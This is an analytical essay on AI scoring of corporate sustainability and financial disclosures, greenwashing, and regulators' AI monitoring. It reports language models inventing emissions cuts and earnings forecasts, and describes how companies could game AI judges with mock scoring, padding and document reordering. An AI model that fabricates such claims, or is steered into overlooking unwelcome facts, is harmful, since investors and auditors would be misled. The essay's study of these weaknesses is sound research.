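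Several of the fixed-accuracy rewrites contained many fabricated claims, including percentage cuts in emissions and actions the company had never mentioned. (The published paper also states that false information appeared only when there were no limits, which contradicts this.) An answer that reports a 10% cut would be better than one that doesn't if the cut had happened, but GPT-4o-mini saw only the text and couldn't know whether it had.

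The prompt may have encouraged these inventions. Chuang and colleagues say that keeping accuracy fixed means adding no fictitious actions or results, but their prompt only forbids turning plans into achievements, not adding new actions. It also asks for tangible actions and measurable progress, which a model that has no such details can provide only by making them up.

The clearest sign of a fault in the judge comes from the strictest set, where the rewriting model made things up least often. In several cases that model replaced useful information with platitudes or turned a clear description into dense prose full of buzzwords, yet the set's average score rose. Chuang and colleagues don't report separate scores for the damaged answers, so the judge may have scored those lower and the better-edited ones high enough to compensate.

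The effect of length is harder to assess. Rewrites that added more text also gained more points, about 0.125 for every 10% of extra text. To test whether length itself raised scores, Chuang and colleagues duplicated the text of each original answer and had the judge rate the doubled version. Most scores stayed the same or fell, and they conclude that the judge was responding to content. The test rules out a judge that only counts words, but not one that rewards padding, because word-for-word repetition looks like an error and new sentences about stewardship look like effort. A better test would add new sentences that contain no facts.

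The same model also wrote and judged the rewrites, so some of the gain may come from the model favoring its own style. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a study of machine-written recommendations for hotels and coffee, avoids this by using GPT-5.2 to judge text from another provider's model. It also has GPT-5.2 compare every sustainability statement with a verified fact, such as a hotel's certificate, and label it supported, unsupported or missing.

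Chuang and colleagues could have done something similar, since they had the original of every rewrite. They could have checked each new sentence against the original to find which rewrites invented claims and which only improved the wording, then calculated the change in separation for the honest rewrites alone. But nobody labelled the rewrites by hand, so the fall in separation from 0.17 to 0.03 combines the effects of fair credit for clearer writing, the judge's errors, and false claims that no reader could have caught from the text alone.

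Somebody improving the judge is interested only in its errors, but an investor relying on the score loses the same information in every case. Chuang and colleagues argue that the judge shouldn't have to catch invented achievements, because company officers have to sign off on the answers. That is a sensible place for the check, but the judge's robustness then depends on somebody at the company reading the draft and striking out the 10%.

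### Rehearsing for the judge

No one appears to have published a repeat of the rewriting test with models from 2026. *Chitchat with AI* (2025) does only the judging half of the experiment, and on a different question. It has an LLM score companies' CDP answers on emission-cutting strategy against an explicit rubric. A current frontier model would probably be better at discounting stock phrases when judging, and would probably be more likely to obey an instruction not to invent facts when rewriting. But its padding would also be harder to recognise. It is unclear whether the better judging would outweigh the better-disguised padding.

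Newer judges still differ. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), several models graded models' work on financial documents, and some were stricter than others. The averages of the three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) were within 0.22 points of one another, and their order depended on which model was judging. The ranking of companies whose disclosures are close in quality could also depend on the judge.

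Machine-drafted answers are now an ordinary part of the questionnaire. In 2026 CDP introduced its own AI tool, which searches a company's existing reports and suggests answers on CDP's platform. Almost 800 customers had early access. ESG Today's *CDP Launches AI Tool to Enable Faster, Easier Sustainability Reporting* reports that CDP's tests found a 40% cut in preparation time and a 60% improvement in "response depth and coverage". Because the tool draws on documents the company has already published, it should be less likely to invent things than GPT-4o-mini was. But depth and coverage are close to what the judge's prompt rewards, and the figures don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

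Companies can also test their answers on a model before submitting them. The advisers SLR Consulting list "mock scoring" alongside drafting among the uses of AI for CDP answers. In the experiment, the model rewrote each answer under each set of limits without learning how it scored, whereas a company with a mock judge can keep revising. Suppose accurate rewrites of Corvane's answer, all of the same length, gain 2.6 pairwise points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If Corvane generated 20 of these accurate rewrites and submitted the one with the highest score, it could expect to gain about 21 points, nearly all of the leaders' 24-point lead.

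That calculation assumes Corvane and the auditor use the same judge. If they use different ones, much of the extra gain should disappear, because the winning draft will have scored well partly through quirks of Corvane's judge. An auditor therefore has a reason to keep the choice of model private or change it from year to year. A word limit might also help, since the gain in ratings was less than half as large when the rewrites had to keep their original length, though shorter answers also left less room for invention.

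### The forewords that students trusted

People also have trouble judging machine-written disclosures. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Perpetuation and Detection of Greenwashing* (*Business Strategy and the Environment*) reports an experiment in which participants used generative AI to write sustainability disclosures and then assessed them. The AI texts contained greenwashing. Participants did little to correct it, and they found the texts more positive and credible than real disclosures.

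*Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible* (White, 2026) describes an exercise that Ruth Dimes and Charl de Villiers set as coursework for postgraduate students at the University of Auckland. The students had ChatGPT write a chief executive's statement for an invented forestry company in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, and were supposed to improve it with further prompts. De Villiers says they mostly took the first output. Dimes then mixed the statements with three real ones and gave them to other students to rate, without saying which were real. These students had been studying sustainability reporting and knew what greenwashing was.

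The researchers measured the texts with the Cheap Talk Index, the share of a company's climate commitments that are vague. Mesicek (2026) reports in *Klingt gut* that the AI-drafted forewords scored more than twice as high as the real ones, and that the students' editing barely changed this. Accounts differ on whether the AI texts made readers more willing to invest. White quotes de Villiers as saying that students preferred the ChatGPT texts on questions such as whether they would invest in the firm. Mesicek writes that they trusted the texts more but were no more willing to invest. In the study's abstract, the researchers mention only that the students found the texts more positive and credible.

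The doubled index is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the forestry company didn't exist. ChatGPT had no emissions table, missed target or bad year to describe, so it could be specific only by inventing details. The real companies, as de Villiers puts it, "had to admit to certain issues". A consultant asked to write a foreword for an imaginary company might have been just as vague. Three real texts are also a very small comparison group, and a foreword may contain only a few commitments. If there are five, relabelling one paragraph moves the index by 0.2. A fairer test would give the model and a human writer the same file of facts about a real company.

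The readers' trust is harder to dismiss, since they could have noticed how little the texts in front of them contained. Mesicek reports that the students noticed this about their own drafts only later, when they reflected on the work. The students had nothing at stake, which Dimes concedes might make a difference, but she adds that many of them would soon be doing this job for a living.

Careful editing may matter more than these students' efforts suggest. In *How Stakeholders Perceive Generative AI in Sustainability Reports*, Brune and Hinsberger ran an online experiment with 96 people in Germany and found that human post-processing played a crucial role in how readers perceived such reports. But they measured perception, and a well-edited report can make a better impression without becoming more specific.

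The index scored the machine-written forewords poorly, but the students rated them highly, just as GPT-4o-mini rated the rewrites highly. This suggests using the index to check prose that a judge rates well. The index would catch a foreword made entirely of good intentions. It would probably miss the refrigeration company's case, because it labels whole paragraphs and all four versions of that answer contain the same 25% target. All four should therefore count as specific, including the one with the invented 10% cut.

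## How companies write for machine readers

In the rewriting test, researchers told the model to improve the companies' answers. Real companies could do the same, but few would admit to writing for a machine, so researchers have to infer it from changes in what companies publish. The best evidence comes from American finance and is older than ChatGPT. In the 2000s, investment funds began to download company filings in bulk and score them with software. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether companies changed their writing in response. The final version, published in 2023, adds a test based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

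### Counting machine readers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) keeps a log of requests for the filings in its online archive. Cao and colleagues counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% of all downloads to 78%. To estimate how many machine readers a company expected for a new filing, the researchers averaged the machine downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters.

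Two findings suggest that software often analysed the text it downloaded, although a download alone doesn't prove this. Five of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were hedge funds that trade by algorithm, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. The first profitable trade after a new filing also came 13 to 22 seconds sooner for companies with one standard deviation more machine downloads (nearly six times as many).

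These companies also made their filings easier for software to process. Cao and colleagues scored five features, including whether software could find the tables and extract the numbers. A 2005 filing by the restaurant chain Applebee's scored badly because it had an untagged table in the middle of the text and referred to more than ten separate files. Ordinary downloads had no clear relation to formatting, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. Regulation may explain part of it, since the SEC phased in a requirement for machine-readable financial statements between 2009 and 2011, but the steepest improvement came before 2008.

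### The word list of 2011

Researchers used to measure the tone of a filing by counting negative words from a Harvard dictionary of general English. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found that almost three-quarters of those words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. In 2011 they published a word list for financial documents, which became the leading one for software that scores tone.

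The list created a natural experiment because it changed how software scored a filing without changing the company's business. If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have cut the listed words after 2011, and by more than other companies did:

effect = (change at companies with many machine readers) − (change at companies with few)

They would have had no similar reason to cut words that were only on the Harvard list.

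The results fit this prediction. After 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a further drop of 0.09 to 0.11 finance-list negative words per 100 words. The average filing has 1.63 per 100, so the drop is about 10 of the 163 in a 10,000-word filing. The use of words on the Harvard list didn't fall, and in one of two estimates it rose. Cao and colleagues suggest that managers replaced words on the newer finance list with synonyms from the older Harvard list.

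Their other results are easiest to compare in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies' scores are spread. These figures, calculated from the published estimates, show the difference that goes with one standard deviation more machine downloads:

| Feature | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Machine-readable formatting | +0.18 to +0.24 |
| Negative words on the finance list, after 2011 | −0.15 to −0.18 |
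| Legal words such as "claimant", after 2011 | −0.18 to −0.19 |
| Words of uncertainty such as "contingency", after 2011 | −0.07 to −0.09 |
| Weak words such as "possibly", after 2011 | −0.16 to −0.20 |
| Strong words such as "must", after 2011 | −0.09 to −0.11 |
| Positive tone of voice on calls with investors | +0.24 to +0.29 |
| Excited tone of voice on those calls | +0.04 to +0.09 |

These differences are modest, and the usual gap between two companies in the same year is probably even smaller. Downloads grew enormously over the period, so much of the sixfold spread is between years rather than companies.

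### Fewer bad words or less bad news

The comparison with the Harvard list is weaker evidence of careful wording than it seems, because good news could produce much the same pattern. If companies with many machine readers simply had fewer problems after the financial crisis, they would have had less reason to write "restatement" or "misstatement", and their count on the finance list would have fallen. Their Harvard count might hardly have moved, because that list includes so many words like "liability" that companies use in good years and bad.

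Cao and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for forced departures of chief executives, restatements of accounts and restructurings, and the result held. Companies with many machine readers and those with few had also followed similar trends until 2011. That year is an imperfect starting point because the list had circulated online since 2009, but other researchers had cited the list only ten times before 2011.

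The reduction also varied with what companies stood to gain or lose. It was about 40% smaller in the industries most exposed to lawsuits, where playing down bad news is riskier. It was larger at companies about to raise a lot of money, though that difference was not significant at the 5% level. Together, these checks make it likely that companies with many machine readers adapted their wording, but the size of the effect is less certain.

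The researchers also found that the ten words companies dropped most, including "restatement", "declined" and "late", became 10% to 35% less frequent after 2011. But that comparison covers all companies, so it doesn't show that machine readers were the reason.

### BERT and the sound of a voice

Cao and colleagues used the release of BERT as a second natural experiment. BERT's output depends on how the words in a sentence relate to one another, so replacing a single word is less likely to change it. The download logs ended in June 2017, so they measured machine readership in two other ways, by the share of a company owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs and by the supply of people with computing degrees in the states where its investors were based.

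After BERT's release, negative sentences fell more at companies that scored higher on either measure. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but the "after" period is only one year, 2019. The researchers also measured tone with FinBERT, a financial version of BERT from a 2020 paper, so companies are unlikely to have tested their 2019 drafts on it. They could, however, have used something similar.

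The researchers also ran voice-analysis software on 43,462 recordings of calls with investors from 2010 to 2016. Executives at companies with more machine downloads sounded more positive, even after the researchers adjusted for whether earnings had beaten forecasts. This test has no before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker evidence that machines were the cause. Funds that use algorithms may simply prefer companies whose executives sound cheerful.

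Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, has said he was coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. Man Group uses such algorithms in its own investing.

### Why a chatbot's mistakes might reward silence

Large language models may also affect whether companies publish anything. Bertomeu, Lin and Liu, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, studied the forecasts that managers voluntarily give investors, mostly about earnings and sales. They found that companies more exposed to AI readers gave fewer forecasts after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Their explanation is that when a company publishes nothing, a chatbot may invent an answer that may make the company look better than the truth would.

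In the model, a manager knows what the company is worth and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. Some investors read for themselves and may miss a report. Others rely on an AI that finds every report but makes up a value when there isn't one. The invented values follow the same distribution as companies' real values, and investors can't tell whether a value was reported or invented.

Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and human readers never miss a report. If all investors read for themselves, nearly every company reports. Investors assume that a silent company has something to hide, so any company worth more than the worst gains by reporting.

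Now suppose that half of all reading goes through the AI. By the model's formula, companies worth less than about 29 stay silent. These are the average prices that investors would put on a company worth 25:

| | Human reader | AI reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports 25 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Company stays silent | 15 | 40 | 27 |

When a company stays silent about its value, human readers notice and assume it is worth less than 29, so they price it at about 15. The AI instead gives investors a random value. If that value is below 29, they assume the AI invented it, because they expect companies worth so little to stay silent, and they price the company at about 15. A company that honestly reports 25 through the AI gets the same price. If the value is higher, investors partly believe it. They also discount true reports above 29, because any of them might be invented, so they price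 a company that reports 40 at only about 33. Both effects encourage silence, and if all investors read through the AI, every company worth less than 50 would stay silent.

The model assumes that the AI always invents an answer when the company hasn't given one. Bertomeu and colleagues present this as a simplification. They also tested GPT-3.5 by asking it 100 times about each of 100 companies' earnings forecasts for 2020. It invented a forecast 61.5% of the time for companies that had given none, and failed to report one 23.3% of the time for companies that had. A current language model that can search the company's filings should be much better at recognising that there is no forecast. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, fewer inventions lead to more disclosure, so this motive for silence should weaken as AI improves.

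### Did AI readers cause the drop in forecasts?

To test the prediction, Bertomeu and colleagues followed 1,252 US companies from 2021 to 2023. They counted a company as exposed to AI if at least one analyst covering it had technical skills or a degree in a technical subject. After the launch, the chance that an exposed company gave any forecast in a quarter fell, relative to other companies, by 19.8% of the sample average. For earnings-per-share forecasts, the fall was 37.0%. The two groups had followed similar trends for seven quarters before the launch, and the gap opened one quarter after the launch.

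The timing fits, but an analyst's degree is a poor guide to AI use. A survey the researchers cite found that 46% of workers with technical degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with business, economics or communication degrees. If analysts are similar, that six-point difference in AI use is a small one to explain a drop of a fifth in forecasting. Bertomeu and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that ChatGPT made the prospects of companies with technically trained analysts harder to predict.

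They also found that the drop was generally larger at companies with foreign operations, where they expect an AI to make more mistakes. But exchange rates and other factors may also make forecasting harder for those companies. The average future earnings of silent companies rose, as the model predicts if better companies are joining the silent group. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out others.

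An experiment with people lends some support to the idea that outside information can make silence more attractive. *When Public Signals Backfire* describes a laboratory game in which players could see a public signal related to what the sender knew. It reports that senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, because receivers used it to guess what silence meant. Theory doesn't always predict less disclosure, however. In *Disclosure under noisy information processing*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show that when disclosure costs little, errors by intermediaries can lead every company to disclose.

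The same motive could apply to environmental claims, though nobody appears to have tested it there. Suppose Corvane publishes no emissions forecast, and an investor's chatbot estimates one from the industry average. If Corvane expects to do worse than average, it gains from the chatbot's mistake. This motive differs from the fear of scrutiny behind greenhushing, but an outsider couldn't tell the two apart.

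### Risk sections that read well

Companies also use AI to write their disclosures, which is a separate practice from writing them for AI to read. Giulia Redigolo and Niccolò Marcarini studied more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of US company filings from 2019 to 2024. *When AI writes risk*, an article from Redigolo's business school, Esade, reports a 38% rise in AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT's launch. Risk sections with more AI-generated sentences were shorter and easier to read, but more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Investors traded less after these filings, and prices reacted less and more slowly.

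A 38% rise means the detector had already classed some sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed. Most of those were probably human boilerplate. If the detector kept making such mistakes at the same rate, they would account for 100 of every 138 sentences flagged after the launch, or 72%. The flagged filings might then seem standardised and uninformative partly because the detector picks out standardised prose.

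It is also unclear whether using AI caused the lower trading. AI may have removed details that investors needed, or companies with nothing new to report may have been more willing to leave the section to a chatbot. Esade suggests two other reasons for the weak reaction: new information is harder to spot in uniform prose, and investors may have stopped reading these sections carefully.

*More Than Human* examines calls with investors from 2015 to 2024 and finds that AI-generated language became widespread and was more positive than other language. But managers with stronger incentives to distort the market's view used less of it, and it did not appear to help them mislead investors. An auditor who treated AI-written prose as a sign of deception could therefore be looking at the wrong companies.

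### Order and format

The most direct claim that companies now write for large language models comes from a news article, Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), which reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. The article names no such company. It cites a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago, in which students rearrange a filing, without rewriting its content, to try to get a better response from a model. This works because some models attend less to the middle of a document. The exercise shows only that companies could do this.

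Finding a fact also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) separates the two steps, noting that a model can find a footnote in a 10-K within seconds if someone asks about it. An auditor who asks for an overall verdict on Corvane's report may get one that leaves out the kiln table, even though the same model could quote the table on request. The auditor can check for this by asking about the table directly, then asking for the verdict again with the sections in a different order to see if it changes, which would show that it depended on the layout.

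File format matters too. USTP's *Study* describes tests that the Austrian university ran in late 2025 with a German business school and nexxar, an agency that produces online reports. The team gave ChatGPT more than 2,500 prompts about 20 listed companies, using GPT-4o and GPT-5. Reports published as web pages (HTML) were three times as likely as PDF reports to appear in the answers. In a separate check of about 200 answers, 71% of those based on HTML were correct, compared with 54% based on PDFs.

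If the 200 answers were split evenly between the formats, the true gap in accuracy could be between about 4 and 30 percentage points. Companies also chose their own formats, so those with web reports may have written clearer reports. And nexxar has a commercial interest in the result.

For an auditor, the change in ChatGPT's sources may matter more. ChatGPT used outside sources 24% of the time when a company published its report as a PDF, but only 7% of the time when the report was in HTML. Using fewer outside sources should reduce mistakes about what the report contains, but an auditor needs them to check whether the report is true. In advice to companies, the business school's Henning Zülch says that those that prepare their data for AI "can determine what potential investors can read about them", which an auditor could take as a warning.

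### Clearer writing and manipulation

Many of these changes are harmless or useful. If Corvane replaces a picture of its kiln table with a properly tagged table, both software and blind people using screen readers can read the figures. Cao and colleagues call this kind of change innocuous or even welcome. Even removing a word can be fair if the software would otherwise misread it as bad news.

To tell clearer writing from manipulation, an auditor could check whether readers answer more factual questions correctly with the new version of a document than with the old one, and whether the new version gets a better overall score. The questions might include how far kiln emissions have fallen. Tagging the table should improve the answers. Changing "we missed our target" to "we continue to progress towards our target" might improve the score while making it harder to learn that Corvane missed the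 target. An edit that raises the score without improving the answers deserves suspicion, whatever the company intended.

This test wouldn't catch a company that wrote clearly and falsely. It also doesn't show who benefits from faster reading. Cao and colleagues found that after a filing came out, the gap between the prices for buying and selling a share widened more at companies with many machine downloads. They take this as a sign that investors with machines had gained an advantage over others. Better formatting had no significant effect on the gap, so it is not clear that unhelpful formatting would protect slower readers.

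### Would secret criteria help?

Companies can adapt to software only if they can work out what it scores well. Cao and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to game a system unless its rules are completely opaque. Some evidence suggests that publishing the rules makes them less useful. After the finance list was published in 2011, its negative words became less useful for predicting share prices. Gaming could explain this, but such signals often fade anyway once investors know about them.

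It is hard for an auditor to keep its language model completely secret, because a company can test its drafts on the same public models. News reports described companies testing drafts on algorithms even before ChatGPT existed. Hiding which model the auditor uses, or rotating among several, would limit this testing but would help less against changes that work on most models, such as a more positive tone.

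Secrecy also has drawbacks for honest companies. Corvane wouldn't know what to improve, and it would struggle to contest being wrongly flagged. Changing the criteria every year would make scores hard to compare, unless the auditor also applied the new criteria to old reports. Nobody appears to have tested whether secret or changing criteria reduce gaming by real companies.

Other defences don't depend on secrecy. Negative words fell less where lawsuits were more likely, which suggests that legal risk restrains companies. Readers can also try to correct for manipulation. In Levy's class, a second group of students tries to undo the bias the first group introduced, though Bloomberg Government doesn't report how well they do. Esade recommends checking whether a company's risks have changed more than its description of them. An auditor could do this for Corvane by comparing two years' reports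 with its record of permits and plant closures over the same period.

A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to announce that it checks for amounts, deadlines, baseline years and agreement between the text and the tables, but to keep private which model it uses, how it words the questions and which sections a person will read in full. The easiest way for Corvane to score well would then be to publish the details that the auditor checks for. Corvane could still make them up, but a regulator with access to the fuel invoices can disprove a false figure for kiln emissions in 2020.

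## Whether scrutiny changes conduct or only wording

If a tool flags Corvane's claimed 25% cut in emissions, nothing happens until someone with the power to make Corvane respond sees the flag and checks it against the 15% in the kiln table. Corvane could then cut its emissions until the claim is true, correct the number to 15%, or delete the sentence. Any of these would clear the flag, but only the first would reduce emissions.

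### From an AI flag to a ruling

The clearest documented cases in which AI flags had consequences come from Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects online adverts, and machine-learning models, including a growing number of LLMs, pick out those that may break a rule. Staff get a weekly list that explains each possible problem, and they decide what to do. The ASA reports that the system scanned 28 million adverts in 2024, ten times as many as the year before. It does not name the models or give an error rate in its briefing.

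In 2023 the ASA ruled against three airlines' adverts on Google. The system had picked up all three adverts, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Recent decisions and use of AI demonstrate ASA's continued focus*. One, from Etihad, promised "environmental advocacy". *Three airline ads banned over misleading environmental claims* reports that Etihad removed the phrase from its paid search adverts in the UK.

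A more recent ruling, ASA's *We Love Holidays Ltd* (2026), concerns adverts for the "Green Garden Eco Resort" and the "Marvida Family Eco Hotel". The ASA saw the adverts on 15 July 2026 and published its ruling on 9 September. It also ruled against Thomas Cook and DialAFlight, and Decision Marketing's *Major travel brands sent packing over ‘eco’ ad claims* reports that none of the three companies had made clear what its claims were based on. In another AI-assisted investigation, the fashion retailer Superdry removed an advert that it said it had produced in error. Peters & Peters' *ESG Enforcement Tracker* records that the ASA still found the claim likely to mislead.

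Claims flagged by AI have led to corrections and rulings. None of these cases ended in a fine, because the ASA cannot impose fines.

All the documented changes were to wording. Etihad could drop "environmental advocacy" without changing its aircraft. "Eco" appears to be part of both hotels' names, so loveholidays could comply by explaining the word or by advertising other hotels. Neither would change how the hotels heat their water. The ASA's job is to stop misleading adverts, so this is not a failure on its part.

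### Five bad adverts in 140,000

After the airline rulings, the ASA monitored about 140,000 air travel adverts and found only five that clearly broke the rules. According to the ASA's *Clearing the air*, all five came from one advertiser, and airlines had generally avoided the misleading phrases or removed them quickly. This is good evidence that an industry can keep its wording within the rules when a regulator is watching.

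The figure is less impressive than it looks, because most adverts make no green claim. The ASA found environmental claims in only 319 of 362,000 adverts by travel agents. At that rate, about 123 of the airlines' 140,000 adverts would include green claims, and the five would be 4% of those. That would still be a good result, but measuring the improvement would require the same count from before the rulings. The system also searched for claims similar to those in the rulings, so it might have missed new misleading phrases.

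The airline rulings don't seem to have changed advertising much outside the airlines. ASA's *Environmental claims in travel agent ads* (2025) judged that 213 of the 319 adverts, or 67%, probably broke the rules, often with words such as "eco-friendly" or "green". Those adverts ran between August 2024 and June 2025, well after the rulings.

If the 23 advertisers responsible had deleted all 213 adverts, the share of green adverts that appeared to follow the rules would have risen from 33% to 100% without any change to hotels or flights. A regulator would notice this only if it counted green claims as well as breaches. The ASA's *Pulse report environmental claims in ads* found environmental claims in about 61,000 of 7.7 million adverts from September to November 2025, but did not assess whether they followed the rules. The ASA could use this figure as a baseline and repeat the count to see whether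 advertisers were making fewer environmental claims.

### A bank can change its loans or its policy

Bank.Green, which campaigns against fossil fuel financing, is building Watchtower, a tool that checks banks' conduct against their published policies using records of the companies they finance (Gottlieb, 2025). If a bank promises to exclude clients that are expanding coal, oil or gas production, Watchtower checks whether any of its clients are doing so. It flags apparent conflicts and links each one to the policy text and the financing data, which come from sources such as the *Banking on Climate Chaos* report. Bank.Green hopes that journalists, campaigners and regulators will use the results.

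Watchtower can find broken promises that a text-only tool would miss because its financing data come from outside the banks' policy pages. But an apparent conflict may not be a breach. Suppose a bank that restricts lending for coal production lends to Corvane, which plans two new coal-fired kilns. Corvane will burn more coal but won't produce any, so the loan is within the bank's rules. Another loan might predate the promise. Gottlieb calls the flags "potential breaches", which is fair because somebody still has to read the definitions and exceptions.

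When a bank's financing really conflicts with its promise, the bank can end the conflict by stopping the financing or by weakening the promise. A tool that compared only current policy with current loans would count both as improvements. Watchtower's developers are therefore also building an archive of past policies to show when a bank has narrowed or delayed a commitment. That archive may be the most useful part of the tool for judging whether scrutiny changed conduct.

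Gottlieb's account, updated in January 2026, gives no accuracy figure and no example of a bank that changed its lending after a flag. Bank.Green was still turning an early prototype into a full dashboard. The group credits its older bank ratings with moving more than £40 million to greener banks. That suggests some customers act on such information, but the sum is small for a large bank, and losing deposits doesn't oblige a bank to drop a coal client.

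### When the company owns the tool

Deloitte's Green Claim Navigator, launched in November 2026, is for companies that make green claims. *Deloitte Launches New Solution to Help Companies Avoid Greenwashing* (Segal, 2026) reports that the tool compares each claim on a company's website, packaging, reports and marketing with the relevant regulations, then suggests rewrites. It also tracks changes in the rules and in how authorities enforce them.

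A company can respond to a flag most directly when it sees the flag first, because it holds the records needed to check it and can change the text before anyone else reads it. If a flag from the Navigator led Corvane's staff to look up the kiln table and print 15% instead of 25%, the public would never see the false figure.

A Deloitte executive describes the Navigator as "proven and tested technology", but Segal's report contains no accuracy figure or documented result. The tool had been on the market for only a month by early December. As with Watchtower, the announcement doesn't name the underlying model.

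When a tool flags a claim, the company's easiest response is to delete it, which can remove true claims along with false ones. Suppose a company called Corvane runs 100 environmental claims through a tool that catches 90% of misleading claims and clears 90% of sound ones. If 20 of the claims are misleading, the tool flags 18 of them and 8 sound ones. Checking all 26 takes time, and losing a true claim hurts Corvane much less than a penalty for a misleading one. Deleting all 26 would keep 18 misleading claims from readers, but also 8 true ones. Corvane would still publish the two misleading claims that the tool missed, which would appear to have passed the check.

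### Fewer claims and the same emissions

The best evidence on conduct comes from laws that made companies report. The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD), the predecessor of today's reporting directive, applied from the 2017 financial year to large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. Zatini, Torricella and della Porta (2026), in *Strategic Silence*, used that threshold to study how the law affected listed European companies.

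Zatini and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity. A company with 510 employees should be much like one with 490, except that the law applies only to the larger one. If claims or emissions jump at the threshold, the law is a likely cause. The researchers sorted companies by their staff numbers in 2016, so that later hiring or layoffs couldn't move them across the threshold, and then examined the years 2019 to 2025.

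Companies just above the threshold made fewer excess claims, meaning talk about sustainability beyond what a statistical model would predict. The abstract describes this decline as robust but gives no figure. Emissions-related performance did not shift comparably, and there was no statistically significant difference in controversies, market value or the cost of raising money. A second measure, the gap between talk and performance, also indicated less exaggeration, but less precisely. Zatini and colleagues suggest that disclosure pressure restrains exaggeration first and may change operations later.

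The finding on emissions doesn't rule out a small cut. Suppose changes in emissions vary between companies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the comparison has 100 companies on each side of the line. The standard error of the difference is then

20 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 2.8 points

A study of that size would usually miss a real cut of 3 points. The result also applies only to companies near the threshold, and a multinational with 100,000 employees may respond differently.

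It is also hard to say how long "later" should be. By 2025, eight years had passed since the directive's first reporting year, long enough to replace a fleet of vans but not most cement kilns. If wording changes first and conduct follows, the difference in emissions should grow towards the end of the period. An average over 2019 to 2025 could hide this trend, so year-by-year results would be a better test.

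Other studies of European reporting laws reached different conclusions. Mid Sweden University's *Mandatory sustainability reporting* describes one that found a wider gap between disclosure and performance after the NFRD took effect. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. When a law makes companies disclose more, the gap widens unless performance also improves, even if every disclosure is true.

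Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) compared reports from before and after the law that replaced the NFRD and found that a larger share of companies' commitments had become vague, as measured by the Cheap Talk Index. Companies also wrote more about risk and in a less opportunistic tone. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes in those years, but the result suggests that companies can exaggerate less without making their claims more precise.

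There is also evidence that disclosure laws can change conduct. In *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026) cite studies by Downar and colleagues and by Fiechter and colleagues as finding that European mandates led companies to strengthen their social responsibility efforts and cut carbon emissions. So although the directive study is good evidence that wording can change without a visible change in emissions, it doesn't establish that this usually happens.

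### More flags from fewer misleading claims

Akyildirim and colleagues' study covers 7,939 companies in 53 countries that introduced ESG disclosure mandates at different times. They used incidents recorded by RepRisk, which tracks bad press about companies, as their measure of misleading communication. After a mandate, a company's chance of such an incident in a given year rose by about 1.1 percentage points, from a base of 3.9%.

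This looks as if the laws made companies less honest, but the number of recorded incidents depends on two things:

share of companies flagged = share that mislead × chance that a misleading company is caught

If 13% of companies mislead the public and 30% of those are caught, 3.9% of all companies are flagged. If a law then cuts the share that mislead to 10% and raises the chance of being caught to 50%, the flagged share rises to 5.0%, even though almost a quarter fewer companies mislead the public.

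Akyildirim and colleagues conclude that the mandates mainly improved detection. The increase was larger among big companies and those that analysts follow, and in countries with strong institutions and free media, where outsiders are best placed to catch a false claim. If companies had instead used the new reports to mislead more, the researchers would have expected the increase where scrutiny was weak. That expectation may be wrong, because closely watched companies also have the most reason to look good, and the study described by Mid Sweden University found symbolic reporting in the industries that stakeholders scrutinised most. Better detection is still a plausible explanation, but nobody knows how the true number of misleading claims changed.

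Share prices fell after companies were flagged for incidents, and the drops were larger once disclosure was mandatory, especially for incidents that were severe, new and widely reported. That gives companies a financial reason to avoid being caught, either by behaving better or by saying less.

A regulator that adopts a better language model will face the same problem as these researchers. Unless it also runs the new model on old documents, it may find more breaches in the first year even if companies have improved.

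### A smaller share of figures in longer reports

A team mainly from the University of Chicago used LLMs to analyse more than 15,000 sustainability documents that over 2,100 US companies published about the years 1998 to 2023. On average, the reports became less specific, less quantitative and more promotional, and the decline in quantitative content was especially clear after 2015. The lead author, Kim (2026), describes the study in *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*, which gives a fuller account than Accounting Today's July 2026 story, *Sustainability reports getting fluffier*.

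Part of the change came from companies that were new to reporting and wrote thinner reports. But specificity and quantitative content also fell at companies that had been reporting since 2015 or earlier. Practice didn't seem to help much. Companies that had reported for longer wrote more concretely than newcomers, but mostly because the kinds of companies that started early tended to write that way anyway.

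The measures are based on sentences, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer numbers. Suppose Corvane's 2015 report had 200 sentences, of which 60 contained a number, and its 2023 report had 600, of which 120 did. The share would have fallen from 30% to 20%, even though the count doubled. Tables and charts also became more common over the period, and moving a number from a sentence into a table makes the prose less quantitative.

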